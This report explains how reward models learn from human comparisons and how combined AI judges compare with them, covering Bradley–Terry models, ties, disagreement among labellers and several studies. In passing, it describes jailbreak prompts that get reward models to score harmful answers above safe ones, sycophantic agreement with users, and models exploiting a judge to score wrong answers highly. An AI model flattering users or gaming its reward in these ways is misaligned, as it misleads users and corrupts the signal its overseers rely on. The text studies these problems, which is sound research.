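# Combining AI judges to model human preferences, compared with reward models trained on human comparisons

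## Background: preference models, AI judges and sources of labels

A preference model predicts which of two answers to the same prompt people would prefer. Developers of large language models use these predictions to train and evaluate their models. The usual kind is a *reward model*, a fine-tuned language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for answers people tend to choose. Developers traditionally train it on *human comparisons*, which are records of which of two answers to a prompt a person picked.

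Another way to get such a number is to prompt several language models to score the answer as judges, then combine their scores with a rule or a fitted function. A fitted function also needs training data, and in some recent work the "preferences" it learns from come from another language model imitating a person. Imitated preferences cost far less than paying people for theirs, but it is less clear whether they measure the same thing.

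### Why training needs a preference model

A language model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to continue text, is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush and then continues with unrelated scraps of web text. Developers correct this with further training, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a central part of it. In the standard recipe, they first teach the model to follow instructions, then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

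RLHF uses human comparisons because nobody can write down what makes an answer good in a form that a computer could optimise. But people can often tell which of two answers is better, even when they could not have written either.

There are too many answers for people to score directly. Reinforcement learning can run for thousands or millions of batches of newly written answers, and every answer needs a score before training can continue. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison in 2026 at about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars. So developers buy a limited number of comparisons and train a model to extrapolate from them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) describes this model as a proxy that supplies the training signal in place of the people whose choices it learned from. Outside reinforcement learning, developers can also use the scores to choose the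 best of several generated answers or to filter a dataset.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that the vast majority of the company's alignment training at the time of Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chat-based RLHF data. Anthropic still collects human preferences. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks for which the company engages crowd workers.

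### One prompt, two answers

Lambert gives an example of two answers to a user's question, "How can I improve my sleep quality?" Answer A is a single sentence that recommends going to bed at the same time each night, avoiding caffeine late in the day, and keeping the bedroom quiet and dark. Answer B is a formatted plan with a list of things to do tonight, a list of daily habits, a one-line rule for readers who want only that, and a suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists.

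In this report, a human comparison is one person's choice between two answers, A and B. Some interfaces allow a tie, and others ask how strongly the person prefers one answer, on a scale of five or eight points. Developers commonly reduce these responses to a choice between the two answers before training on them. The choice is relative, so a person could pick B even if it is wrong, because A is worse.

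A *judge* is a language model prompted to do the same work. In one influential prompt, written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the judge receives a question and two answers and must return a verdict of A, B or tie. Its instructions are to consider helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other qualities, and to ignore the answers' length and order.

Other judges score one answer at a time using a *rubric*, a set of written instructions that specify what to look at and what each score means. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) wrote ten rubrics, each for a different quality. Their truthfulness rubric runs from 0 to 4. It caps the score at 0.9 if any core claim is demonstrably false and instructs the judge not to penalise tone or usefulness, since other judges cover those. Rubrics can also be much narrower. Lambert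 reproduces one written for a single request about a museum exhibition, and its first criterion is that the answer contain exactly five artifacts.

Suppose that three of the judges from Sprejer and colleagues' set score the two sleep answers as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Judge | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Conciseness | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Explanatory depth | 1.2 | 3.4 |

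An *aggregator* is the rule or fitted function that turns several judges' outputs, such as these six numbers, into one score per answer. A plain average puts B ahead, 3.0 to 2.8. Counting conciseness twice puts A ahead, 3.0 to about 2.8, even though the judges' scores are the same. In a blog post about the same project, co-author José Faustino calls the choice of this function "the judge joining problem". Faustino argues that taking the highest score is a bad solution, because an answer could then get a high final score from one faulty judge even if all the others scored it low.

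Faustino gives two reasons to use several judges. A model trained on a single judge's scores may find a trick that earns high scores for wrong answers, and combining different judges may cancel out their biases. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, describes pooling as the standard remedy for the bias of any one judge, but points out that pools often mix judges of very different reliability, and a plain average weights them equally. Expecting biases to cancel also assumes that the judges err independently. If all three judges above accepted the same false claim about caffeine, averaging their scores would not correct the error.

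A *persona* is a described character that a language model imitates when it labels answers. Sprejer and colleagues wrote 14 of these, including a child aged 8 to 12 who likes simple and encouraging explanations, a lawyer who wants precise language and attention to edge cases, and a non-native speaker who needs plain vocabulary. The prompt gives the model a name and a short biography, shows it a task and one answer, and asks how much it personally likes the answer on a scale from 0 to 10. It explicitly tells the model that no rubric applies, whereas the rubric-based judges in their system are given a standard to apply. The child might prefer answer A, while the lawyer might prefer answer B for its line about seeing a clinician.

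A *simulated preference label* is a rating or choice that a language model makes and a developer uses as if a person had made it. The model doesn't need a persona to produce one. It also doesn't have to choose between two answers, since ratings convert easily into comparisons. One simple method is to pair the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

Judges and simulated labels are easy to confuse because the same output can serve as either. If a language model reads the two sleep answers and replies "B", a developer who accepts that reply as the verdict is using the model as a judge. If the developer combines the reply with others in an aggregator, it is one of several inputs. If the developer trains a second model to reproduce the reply, it is a label.

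### Input and labels are separate choices

Combined AI judges and reward models can differ in two independent ways. The first is the preference model's *input*, which may be the text of the prompt and answer or only the judges' assessments of them. The second is the *labels* used to fit the model, which may be human comparisons or simulated labels. Some methods need no preference labels.

The standard RLHF reward model takes text as input and is trained on human comparisons. Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, also uses text as input but gets its labels from a language model. The language model sees a prompt, two answers and one or more written principles, and picks the answer that fits the principles better. The developers then train on these picks. The MT-Bench judge also takes text as input, but it follows instructions without being fitted to a set of preferences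 for the task.

Judge scores allow the same three options. *PReMISE* (2026) describes a test in which the model DeepSeek-V3 scores both answers in a pair on every rubric in a set, and a logistic regression learns to predict the human choice from the score differences. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) includes aggregators fitted to between 50 and 400 votes at a time from LMArena, a public site where people compare the answers of anonymous models. Judges can therefore be combined using human labels, although Sprejer and colleagues fitted their aggregator to persona ratings instead.

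An aggregator can also work without labels, as averaging does. More elaborate methods estimate how far to trust each judge from the judges' outputs alone. Ahn does this with ratings, by assuming they reflect a hidden quality, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) presents a version for judges that choose between two answers.

| Source of labels | The model reads the text | The model sees judges' outputs |
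|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | The standard RLHF reward model | Logistic regression on rubric scores, in *PReMISE* |
| Simulated labels | A reward model trained on AI choices, as in Constitutional AI | A function fitted to persona ratings, by Sprejer and colleagues |
| None | A single prompted judge, such as the one for MT-Bench | A plain average, or the reliability model of Ahn |

In this debate, "reward model" usually means the combination at the top left, text with human comparisons. "Combined" or "aggregated" judges usually means judge outputs with simulated labels or none. Comparing the two therefore changes both the input and the labels. If the judges do worse, the cause may be that the ten scores omit information in the text, or that the personas' preferences differ from people's, and the result alone cannot show which. A cleaner test changes only the input or only the labels.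 Fitting an aggregator and a reward model to the same human comparisons isolates the effect of the input. To isolate the effect of the labels, one can train two copies of the same reward model, one on human labels and the other on simulated labels.

In practice, systems don't always fit neatly into one row of the table. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a reward model that reads text and learns from a mixture of labels, with human labelling guiding a larger effort by language models. In the table, "none" means only that nobody supplied preference labels for the task at hand. The language model used as a judge has normally already been through preference training, and Lambert notes that developers train the leading models extensively for judging, so human preferences have already influenced the judge, though less visibly.

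### Questions behind the comparison

Judging from the table, the two methods seem more similar than their names imply. The logistic regression in *PReMISE* is trained on the same kind of data as an ordinary reward model. Reward models generally use a closely related model, the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is chosen over the other. How much the methods differ when the labels are the same is partly a mathematical question.

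Sprejer and colleagues could not test whether simulated labels approximate human judgement, because their study contains no human labels. They acknowledge this, along with the risk of circularity when language models supply both the scores and the target. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends AI feedback for well-defined tasks with objective measures of success, and human feedback for tasks that depend on values or on subtle, subjective context. The sleep question probably falls between the two.

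The answer also depends on whose judgement is meant. Most judges are meant to predict a pooled signal, such as the average rating, and *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) points out that a judge can match the consensus without faithfully simulating any individual. If six people in ten prefer answer B, a judge that always picks B agrees with the majority every time but is wrong about four people in ten. Using personas to address this assumes that a model told to be a certain kind of person will adopt that person's view. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) warns that the instruction may instead call up the model's stereotypes of the group, moving its predictions away from what members of the group actually think.

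Price is a strong reason to replace human labels with simulated ones, since Lambert puts a judgement from a frontier model at under one cent. However, Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but not very biased, while synthetic preference data are biased but not very noisy. Noise tends to average out over many examples, but bias does not. Suppose the labelling model slightly prefers answers with headings and bullet points. A person labelling the sleep answers might choose B for its formatting one day and A for its brevity the next, but the labelling model will favour B every time. The preference model trained on its labels will learn the same bias, and reinforcement learning will then push the assistant towards headings and bullet points whether or not its users want them.

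## How a reward model learns from human comparisons

A reward model learns less from human comparisons than people often assume. Each comparison records which answer a person picked, but not how strongly they preferred it or whether another person would have picked the same one.

### From choices to scores

The two answers in a comparison usually come from the model in training, and a labeller picks one. If labellers rank several answers at once, developers often split the ranking into pairs, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats reward modelling as a kind of voting. The reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs the score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this layer usually computes the score from the model's internal state at the last token of the answer.

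Nobody tells the model what number an answer deserves, so it needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the two scores, then

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns a difference into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a large lead gives nearly 1. When a person has chosen A over B, the loss for that pair is

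−log σ(r_A − r_B),

which is small if the model gave a high probability to the choice the person made. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the total loss over all pairs as small as possible.

Suppose the reward model scores the short sleep answer, A, at 1.2 and the formatted plan, B, at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is 0.69. If the labeller picks A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 1.17, and the resulting correction to the scores is more than twice as large.

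Adding 5 to both scores makes them 6.2 and 5.4 but leaves the difference, the probability and the loss unchanged. The reward model learns only differences between scores, and only for answers to the same prompt, because labellers don't compare an answer about sleep with one about tax. A score of 6.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, whereas a judge's score of 3.6 out of 4 on a written rubric is supposed to have one.

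During reinforcement learning, the developer also penalises the language model for moving too far from its starting point. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here r is the answer's score, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If A scores 0.8 higher than B, training multiplies A's odds against B by 2.2 when β is 1 and by 55 when β is 5. Small errors in the scores can therefore change the assistant a lot, even before the language model finds answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

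Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges this solution so that an answer's reward depends on how much more probable the answer is under the language model being trained than under the starting model. The developer puts that reward into the same Bradley–Terry loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula has no outcome for a person who likes both answers equally. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The labeller had to choose one, but across ten reward models fitted to the dataset, the average difference between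 the two answers' scores was only 0.0027.

Davidson's extension of 1970 adds a third outcome. Writing s_A for e^(r_A) and s_B for e^(r_B), it gives

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B + 2ν√(s_A s_B)),

P(tie) = 2ν√(s_A s_B) / (s_A + s_B + 2ν√(s_A s_B)).

The parameter ν sets how readily people declare a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set it to 1, so that two equal answers tie half the time. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, point out that the extension satisfies Luce's axiom, a basic assumption about choice that also underlies the Bradley–Terry model. So among people who pick a winner, the odds of choosing A over B are still s_A to s_B.

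If answer A scores 1.2, answer B scores 0.4 and the tie parameter ν is 1, 36% of people choose A, 16% choose B and 48% call a tie. If the interface has no tie button and the people who would have pressed it choose at random, A gets about 60% of the votes. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to those votes gives a score difference of 0.4, half the true difference of 0.8. Liu and colleagues proved a similar result for an earlier tie model by Rao and Kupper. Replacing ties with random choices moves the scores of two answers closer together but doesn't reverse their order.

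Many developers discard close pairs instead. Under Davidson's model, this distorts the scores less, because the remaining votes still split 36 to 16 and the fitted difference is still 0.8. But it discards almost half the data in this example, including the evidence about which answers people find equally good. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on reward models for generated video, reports that ordinary Bradley–Terry training often leaves large gaps between the scores of tied answers, and that a loss with a tie outcome brings those gaps close to zero.

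Adding tied pairs to the training data while keeping the ordinary loss doesn't work either. Chen and colleagues tried this with DPO on translation and summarisation, using automatic scores to find near-equal pairs and labelling the slightly better answer as the winner. Performance fell, but not when they labelled the pairs as ties and used a loss that allowed for them.

In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people where an advertisement should appear in a chatbot's answer. They kept ties throughout because indifference is informative when two versions differ only in the advertisement's position. They fitted Davidson's model with an extra term for any tendency to favour the version shown first.

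### One score for people who disagree

A 69–31 split could come from people making noisy judgements of the same underlying quality, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, or from two groups with clear but different preferences. The fitted scores would be the same in both cases.

Suppose 70% of people gain 1 unit of benefit from getting answer A instead of answer B, the other 30% lose 10 units, and everyone always picks the answer that is better for them. A wins 70% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But the average benefit of A over B is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, which favours B. The comparisons would be the same if the minority lost only 0.1 units each, even though the average would then favour A.

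Noise in people's choices would help here. If each person chose according to a Bradley–Terry model of their own benefits, people in the majority would pick A only 73% of the time, and people in the minority would almost never pick it. A's overall share would fall to 51% and the learned difference to 0.05. People with stronger preferences choose more consistently, so the comparisons contain some information about intensity. That information isn't enough to put B ahead in this example, and Halpern and colleagues show that it isn't possible in general to tell from pooled win rates which answer has the higher average benefit.

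Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the fitted scores measure when people's choices depend on *hidden context*, which is anything that affects the choices but isn't part of the model's input, such as who the labeller is. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A chatbot trained on all users' pooled choices mentions the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

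They proved that, with hidden context, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a person prefers an answer to the others in the pool. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the loss is at its minimum, each answer's predicted average win rate against the other answers equals its actual average win rate. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must put the answers in the same order as their actual win rates.

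Borda counts depend on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose 60% of people prefer the short sleep answer, A, and 40% prefer the plan, B. With only these two answers, A gets the higher score. Now add C, a padded copy of B that everyone finds slightly worse. The majority ranks them A, B, C, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. A Bradley–Terry fit scores B about 0.3 higher than A, although people's preferences between A and B haven't changed.

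This could matter in practice because language models easily produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies. They also note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. This amounts to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats. A would come first under that rule, so this routine step can change which answer the reward model prefers.

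The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a model that can give any score to any answer. Real reward models use the same weights to score every answer, which lets them generalise but also creates new errors. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that a restricted model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every labeller agrees which is better.

Disagreement doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every answer, Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by average benefit. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) gives a limit on how bad the result can be when each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model and benefits lie between 0 and 1. The best answer's average benefit is at most 1.17 times the Borda winner's if people's choices depend only weakly on their benefits (a sensitivity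 of 1), and at most 6.4 times if the sensitivity is 5.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found the effect in trained reward models. In the HH-RLHF dataset, some labellers chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. A model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with under 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data. However, the harmlessness-only model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The researchers propose predicting a range of scores for each answer and being cautious when the range is wide. In one version, this reduced the rate at which harmful answers scored higher from 32% to 13%.

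Better data could also help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population. Unlike choices, numerical ratings directly record how strong a preference is, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on people's benefits recovers the average. Sprejer and colleagues used 0-to-10 persona ratings, but averaging them only makes sense if a 7 means the same thing for every persona.

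### How often people agree, and how often reward models are right

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. The two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers agreed with each other, the two groups still gave different labels for 23.6% of pairs and chose opposite winners for 9.2%. These are probably the easier pairs, so Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum.

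How much people agree varies with the task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. In *TASTE* (2026), a graphic design dataset, on average 74.1% of a five-person panel voted with the majority.

Vote totals are much more stable than individual votes. Ai and colleagues repeatedly split their data in half and used each half to estimate which advertisement positions people preferred overall. The two halves gave nearly identical results, with a reliability of about 0.97. In Jha's data, the expert and crowd labels ranked the six language models in exactly the same order, but Jha estimates that with ten models there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing place. Jha also suggests, without testing it, that reward models inherit the disagreement over individual pairs. Buying more labels won't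 remove a consistent difference between experts and crowd workers.

Disagreement between people limits how many individual votes a reward model can predict, as it does for a judge. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, trained a reward model on 20,160 human comparisons of websites built by coding models, then tested it on 6,858 later votes, excluding ties. It predicted 68.2% of the votes from the code alone and 70.2% when it also had recordings of a software agent using the websites, compared with 50% for random guessing. It is hard to say how much of the remaining 30% is model error without knowing how often voters would agree about the same websites.

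Other benchmarks, like *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), test reward models on areas such as factuality, mathematics and safety instead of measuring agreement with recorded votes. In most of its 1,865 cases, the reward model must identify one good answer among four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). Malik and colleagues found that models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench, so high scores on the older test are a poor guide to current accuracy.

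In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write pairs of good answers in which only one met a particular user's stated needs. Gemini 3 Flash, used as a judge, had the best result in any subject area, 75.9%. Bradley–Terry models fine-tuned for the task scored between 57.5% and 60.9%. The general-purpose models received no information about the user in the main test, so some of their errors were unavoidable. Simulating individual annotators aims to predict what one person wants, which requires knowing something about that person.

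### Biases and gaps in human labels

Labellers who can't check whether an answer is correct have to rely on how it reads. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that they may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. Hiring experts should help, but Jha's results show that experts also disagree, so an expert's choice isn't necessarily right.

People also tend to favour longer answers. This is partly reasonable, since longer answers often contain more useful information, but a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Chi and colleagues saw a related problem when they used their reward models to train a coding model. A reward model given only the code encouraged longer code, while one given only recordings of the websites in use reduced the growth in length by 35.7%, with comparable quality. The human voters had compared working websites, so they probably weren't choosing long code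 for its own sake. The reward model may have learned that longer code tended to go with what they liked. Conflicting labels can have a similar effect. Skywork-Reward-V2 reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format.

Another common concern is that people reward *sycophancy*, meaning inappropriate agreement with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three sets of human comparisons. The researchers used a language model to rate how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a test set of 299 answers, the model's verdicts matched the majority of three human raters 92% of the time.

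In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with labellers from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. For valid factual claims, the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The researchers conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter people.

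Some datasets may still have a bias towards agreement. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, a larger gap than for valid factual claims. In Community Alignment, labellers slightly favoured the less agreeable answer in such cases. The bias therefore seems to depend on who the labellers are and what the developer asks them to do. Even when labellers are right to favour agreement, a reward model might learn that agreement is good without learning when it is justified.

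A labeller's choice between two answers may not express a real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the standard method assumes that people already have a preference between the answers, that the labelling task captures it, and that combining labels recovers the true signal when people disagree. These assumptions may hold better for some questions than for others. A person who has never thought about a topic still has to choose an answer, and the dataset records that choice the same way as a firm opinion.

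Even a labeller's firm preference is only a proxy for whether an answer helps. Someone who asks how to sleep better wants to sleep better, but labellers choose between the two answers about sleep after reading them, without trying the advice.

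## Learning to combine judge scores

An aggregator fitted to human comparisons can use the same formula as an ordinary reward model. Only the input differs.

### A Bradley–Terry model that reads scores

Suppose several judges score each answer. Write s_A for the list of scores that answer A receives and s_B for the list that answer B receives. The simplest fitted aggregator gives each judge a weight and adds up the weighted scores, so that r_A = w·s_A and r_B = w·s_B. Putting these totals into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

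P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = σ(w·s_A − w·s_B) = σ(w·(s_A − s_B)).

The last expression is a logistic regression whose inputs are the differences between the judges' scores. It is also a Bradley–Terry reward model that takes judge scores as input instead of text. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes ordinary reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula with the binary logit, a standard model of choice between two options.

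Suppose three judges score two answers, one judge each for truthfulness, clarity and depth. Answer A is 1.0 point ahead on truthfulness, 0.5 behind on clarity and 1.0 behind on depth. If the fitted weights are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the weighted difference is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the predicted chance that a person picks A is σ(0.3) = 0.57. A plain average of the same differences is −0.17, which favours B.

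The weights are learned from the human comparisons. In the example, the model gave A a probability of 0.57. If the labeller picks A, training changes each weight in proportion to 0.43 times that judge's score difference, so the truthfulness weight rises and the other two fall. If the labeller picks B, the weights move the other way, and slightly further because the model gave B a lower probability. Training can't get stuck at a low point of the loss that isn't the lowest, as it could with a large neural network.

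The final layer of an ordinary reward model also computes a weighted sum, applying learned weights to the thousands of numbers in the language model's internal state. Nobody chose what those numbers stand for, and training changes the model that produces them. An aggregator instead has a handful of named inputs, and the judges that produce them stay fixed. It can also combine the scores in ways other than a weighted sum, since any function f of the scores gives a Bradley–Terry model if P(A beats B) = σ(f(s_A) − f(s_B)).

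Because the formula is the same, swapping text for judge scores does nothing about the problems of pooling comparisons from people who disagree.

Many systems don't fit weights. The main methods in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) all average rubric scores with equal weights, and learned weights appear only in an additional experiment. Equal weights suit that study because it defines the best answer as the one that satisfies the most criteria, but people don't necessarily choose between answers that way.

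### What the restriction costs and what it buys

If two answers get the same score from every judge, the aggregator must score them equally, even if people prefer one. In the sleep example, answer B suggests seeing a clinician if the trouble persists. If labellers like that line but none of the judges' scores reflect it, the aggregator can't learn to reward it, however much preference data it has, while a reward model that reads the text could. Fixing this requires changing the judges. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) does this by using preference data to learn the wording of the criteria instead of numerical weights.

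The restriction can also help, because an aggregator can't learn to reward bullet points for their own sake unless the judges' scores already depend on them.

Combining ten judges means estimating ten weights, compared with billions of parameters in a fine-tuned language model, so it needs far fewer human comparisons. The weights are also easy to interpret: if a judge's weight is 0.8, a one-point lead on its score multiplies a response's odds of being chosen by e^0.8, or about 2.2, as long as the other scores stay the same. That condition matters because judges' scores usually rise and fall together. If the helpfulness and depth judges nearly always agree, it is hard to tell from the data how much weight each should get.

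### Results with human labels

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) built this kind of model in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*. They prompted a language model to score answers from 1 to 10 on 13 features, including helpfulness, factuality and attention to the user's context. They added the answer's length as a 14th feature and fitted a weight for each feature to human comparisons. They sampled 20,000 examples each from HH-RLHF and SHP, a dataset of replies to Reddit posts.

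Their main test compares two preference models that differ in little except their input. The researchers used Flan-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters, as the judge for the aggregator and also fine-tuned it into an ordinary reward model on the same data. Each preference model then picked the best of 16 answers written by a smaller model, and Claude 2 compared the pick with a random answer from the same 16. On HH-RLHF, the aggregator's picks won 74% of the time and the reward model's won 59%. On SHP, they won 58% and 56% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the aggregator's picks won 81% of the time on HH-RLHF and 67% on SHP.

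Combining scores explains only a small part of the gap on HH-RLHF. Flan-T5's helpfulness score alone won 71% of the time, well ahead of the reward model. The top six features reached 75%, and all 14 reached 74%. Go and colleagues suggest that their dataset was too small for the ordinary reward model, whereas a prompted judge draws on what it learned in earlier training. In support of this, reward models that other developers trained on larger datasets reached 83% on HH-RLHF and 62% on SHP. The verdicts also came from Claude 2 rather than people, and Claude 2 may favour answers that another language model had rated highly.

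The evidence that aggregators need less data is more direct. Go and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate samples of comparisons and checked whether the two gave similar scores. Aggregators agreed consistently once each was trained on more than about 500 comparisons, while ordinary reward models agreed poorly, especially when trained on small samples.

They also tested what happens when a developer searches harder for high-scoring answers. They used an existing reward model in place of people to give each answer a "true" score. They then selected the best of up to 256 answers and tracked whether the true score rose along with the score used for selection. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.93 on both datasets for the Flan-T5 aggregator, compared with 0.67 on HH-RLHF and 0.06 on SHP for the ordinary reward model.

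The fitted weights depended heavily on which model was the judge. On the same human comparisons, helpfulness had the largest weight (0.246) with GPT-3.5 but almost none (0.037) with Flan-T5. Attention to context had a weight of 0.043 with GPT-3.5 and 0.420 with Flan-T5. Readability had a negative weight with Flan-T5, though people presumably don't prefer answers that are hard to read. A weight reflects how much one judge's score helps predict choices once the other scores are known, not how much people care about the quality the judge is named after.

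#### Weights for each annotator

One set of weights also assumes that everyone combines the qualities in the same way. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Rubric*, dropped that assumption. They had GPT-3.5 answer nine questions about a conversation between a user and an IT support assistant. Eight covered specific qualities such as conciseness and citations, and the ninth asked how satisfied the user would be. The input x to their aggregator is the list of probabilities that GPT-3.5 gave to each possible answer. A small neural network then computes

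z₁ = σ((W₁ + W₁ᵃ)[1; x]) and z₂ = σ((W₂ + W₂ᵃ)[1; z₁]),

and turns z₂ into a probability for each rating, from 1 to 4, that annotator a might give. Everyone shares the weights W₁ and W₂, while W₁ᵃ and W₂ᵃ are corrections for one annotator. The 1 in the brackets adds a constant term to each layer.

The network learned from 741 sets of ratings by 24 professional annotators, who had read simulated conversations. It was then tested on 223 conversations that 13 of the annotators held themselves. GPT-3.5's satisfaction ratings had a typical error of 0.90 points, worse than the 0.82 from always guessing the average. The network reduced the error to 0.42 and raised the correlation with the annotators' ratings from 0.14 to 0.35. Without the personal corrections, its error was 0.60 and its correlation 0.20, so much of the benefit came from learning how each person rates.

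Hashemi and colleagues infer from the lower error that the network explains about three quarters of the variance in satisfaction ratings, but a correlation of 0.35 normally corresponds to about an eighth. These two estimates are hard to reconcile, and the correlation is the safer measure of how well the network ranks conversations.

When the researchers instead gave the network the annotators' own answers to the eight specific questions, the correlation rose to 0.72. The network could therefore predict satisfaction fairly well from accurate information about the eight qualities, and the main weakness was GPT-3.5's judgement of them. The study did not compare the network with an ordinary reward model.

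#### Weights that depend on the prompt

Safety should probably count for more in an answer about explosives than in one about algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a model called ArmoRM that lets the weights vary in this way. They took an existing Bradley–Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict ratings for 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small second network reads the prompt and outputs 19 weights, which are never negative and sum to 1. The final score is

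R = g(x)·r′,

where g(x) is the list of weights for prompt x and r′ is the list of predicted ratings after a correction for length. The correction is necessary because most of the ratings rose with verbosity, and weights that can't be negative can't cancel that out. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others, chosen so that the correlation with verbosity disappeared. They fitted the weighting network to preference pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

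ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from and 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. Most of the improvement was in reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and in a set of difficult chat questions (65.1 to 76.8). The score on easier chat questions fell slightly, from 99.4 to 96.9.

The structure alone may not explain this, because ArmoRM also learned from eight datasets of ratings and ten of preferences, including ratings by GPT-4, which gave it information the original reward model may have lacked. Its 19 "judges" are also readings of a reward model's internal state, not separate prompted models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* later reported 97.8 on the same benchmark for an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on better-curated preference data.

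#### Few labels and many labels

In the most informative recent comparison, *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 language models to compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 separate attributes such as clarity and specificity. For each model and each of 17 data sources, they fitted 87 weights to predict the source's preference labels from the model's attribute judgements. On held-out pairs, the weighted judgements agreed with the labels 72.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.5% for the models' own overall verdicts, and agreement improved for all 21 models. The average gain was smaller, about 4 points, without one source in which differences in style made the labels unusually easy to predict.

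For four of the models, Cao and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning the judge on the same labels. The table gives the percentage of held-out labels that each version predicted correctly.

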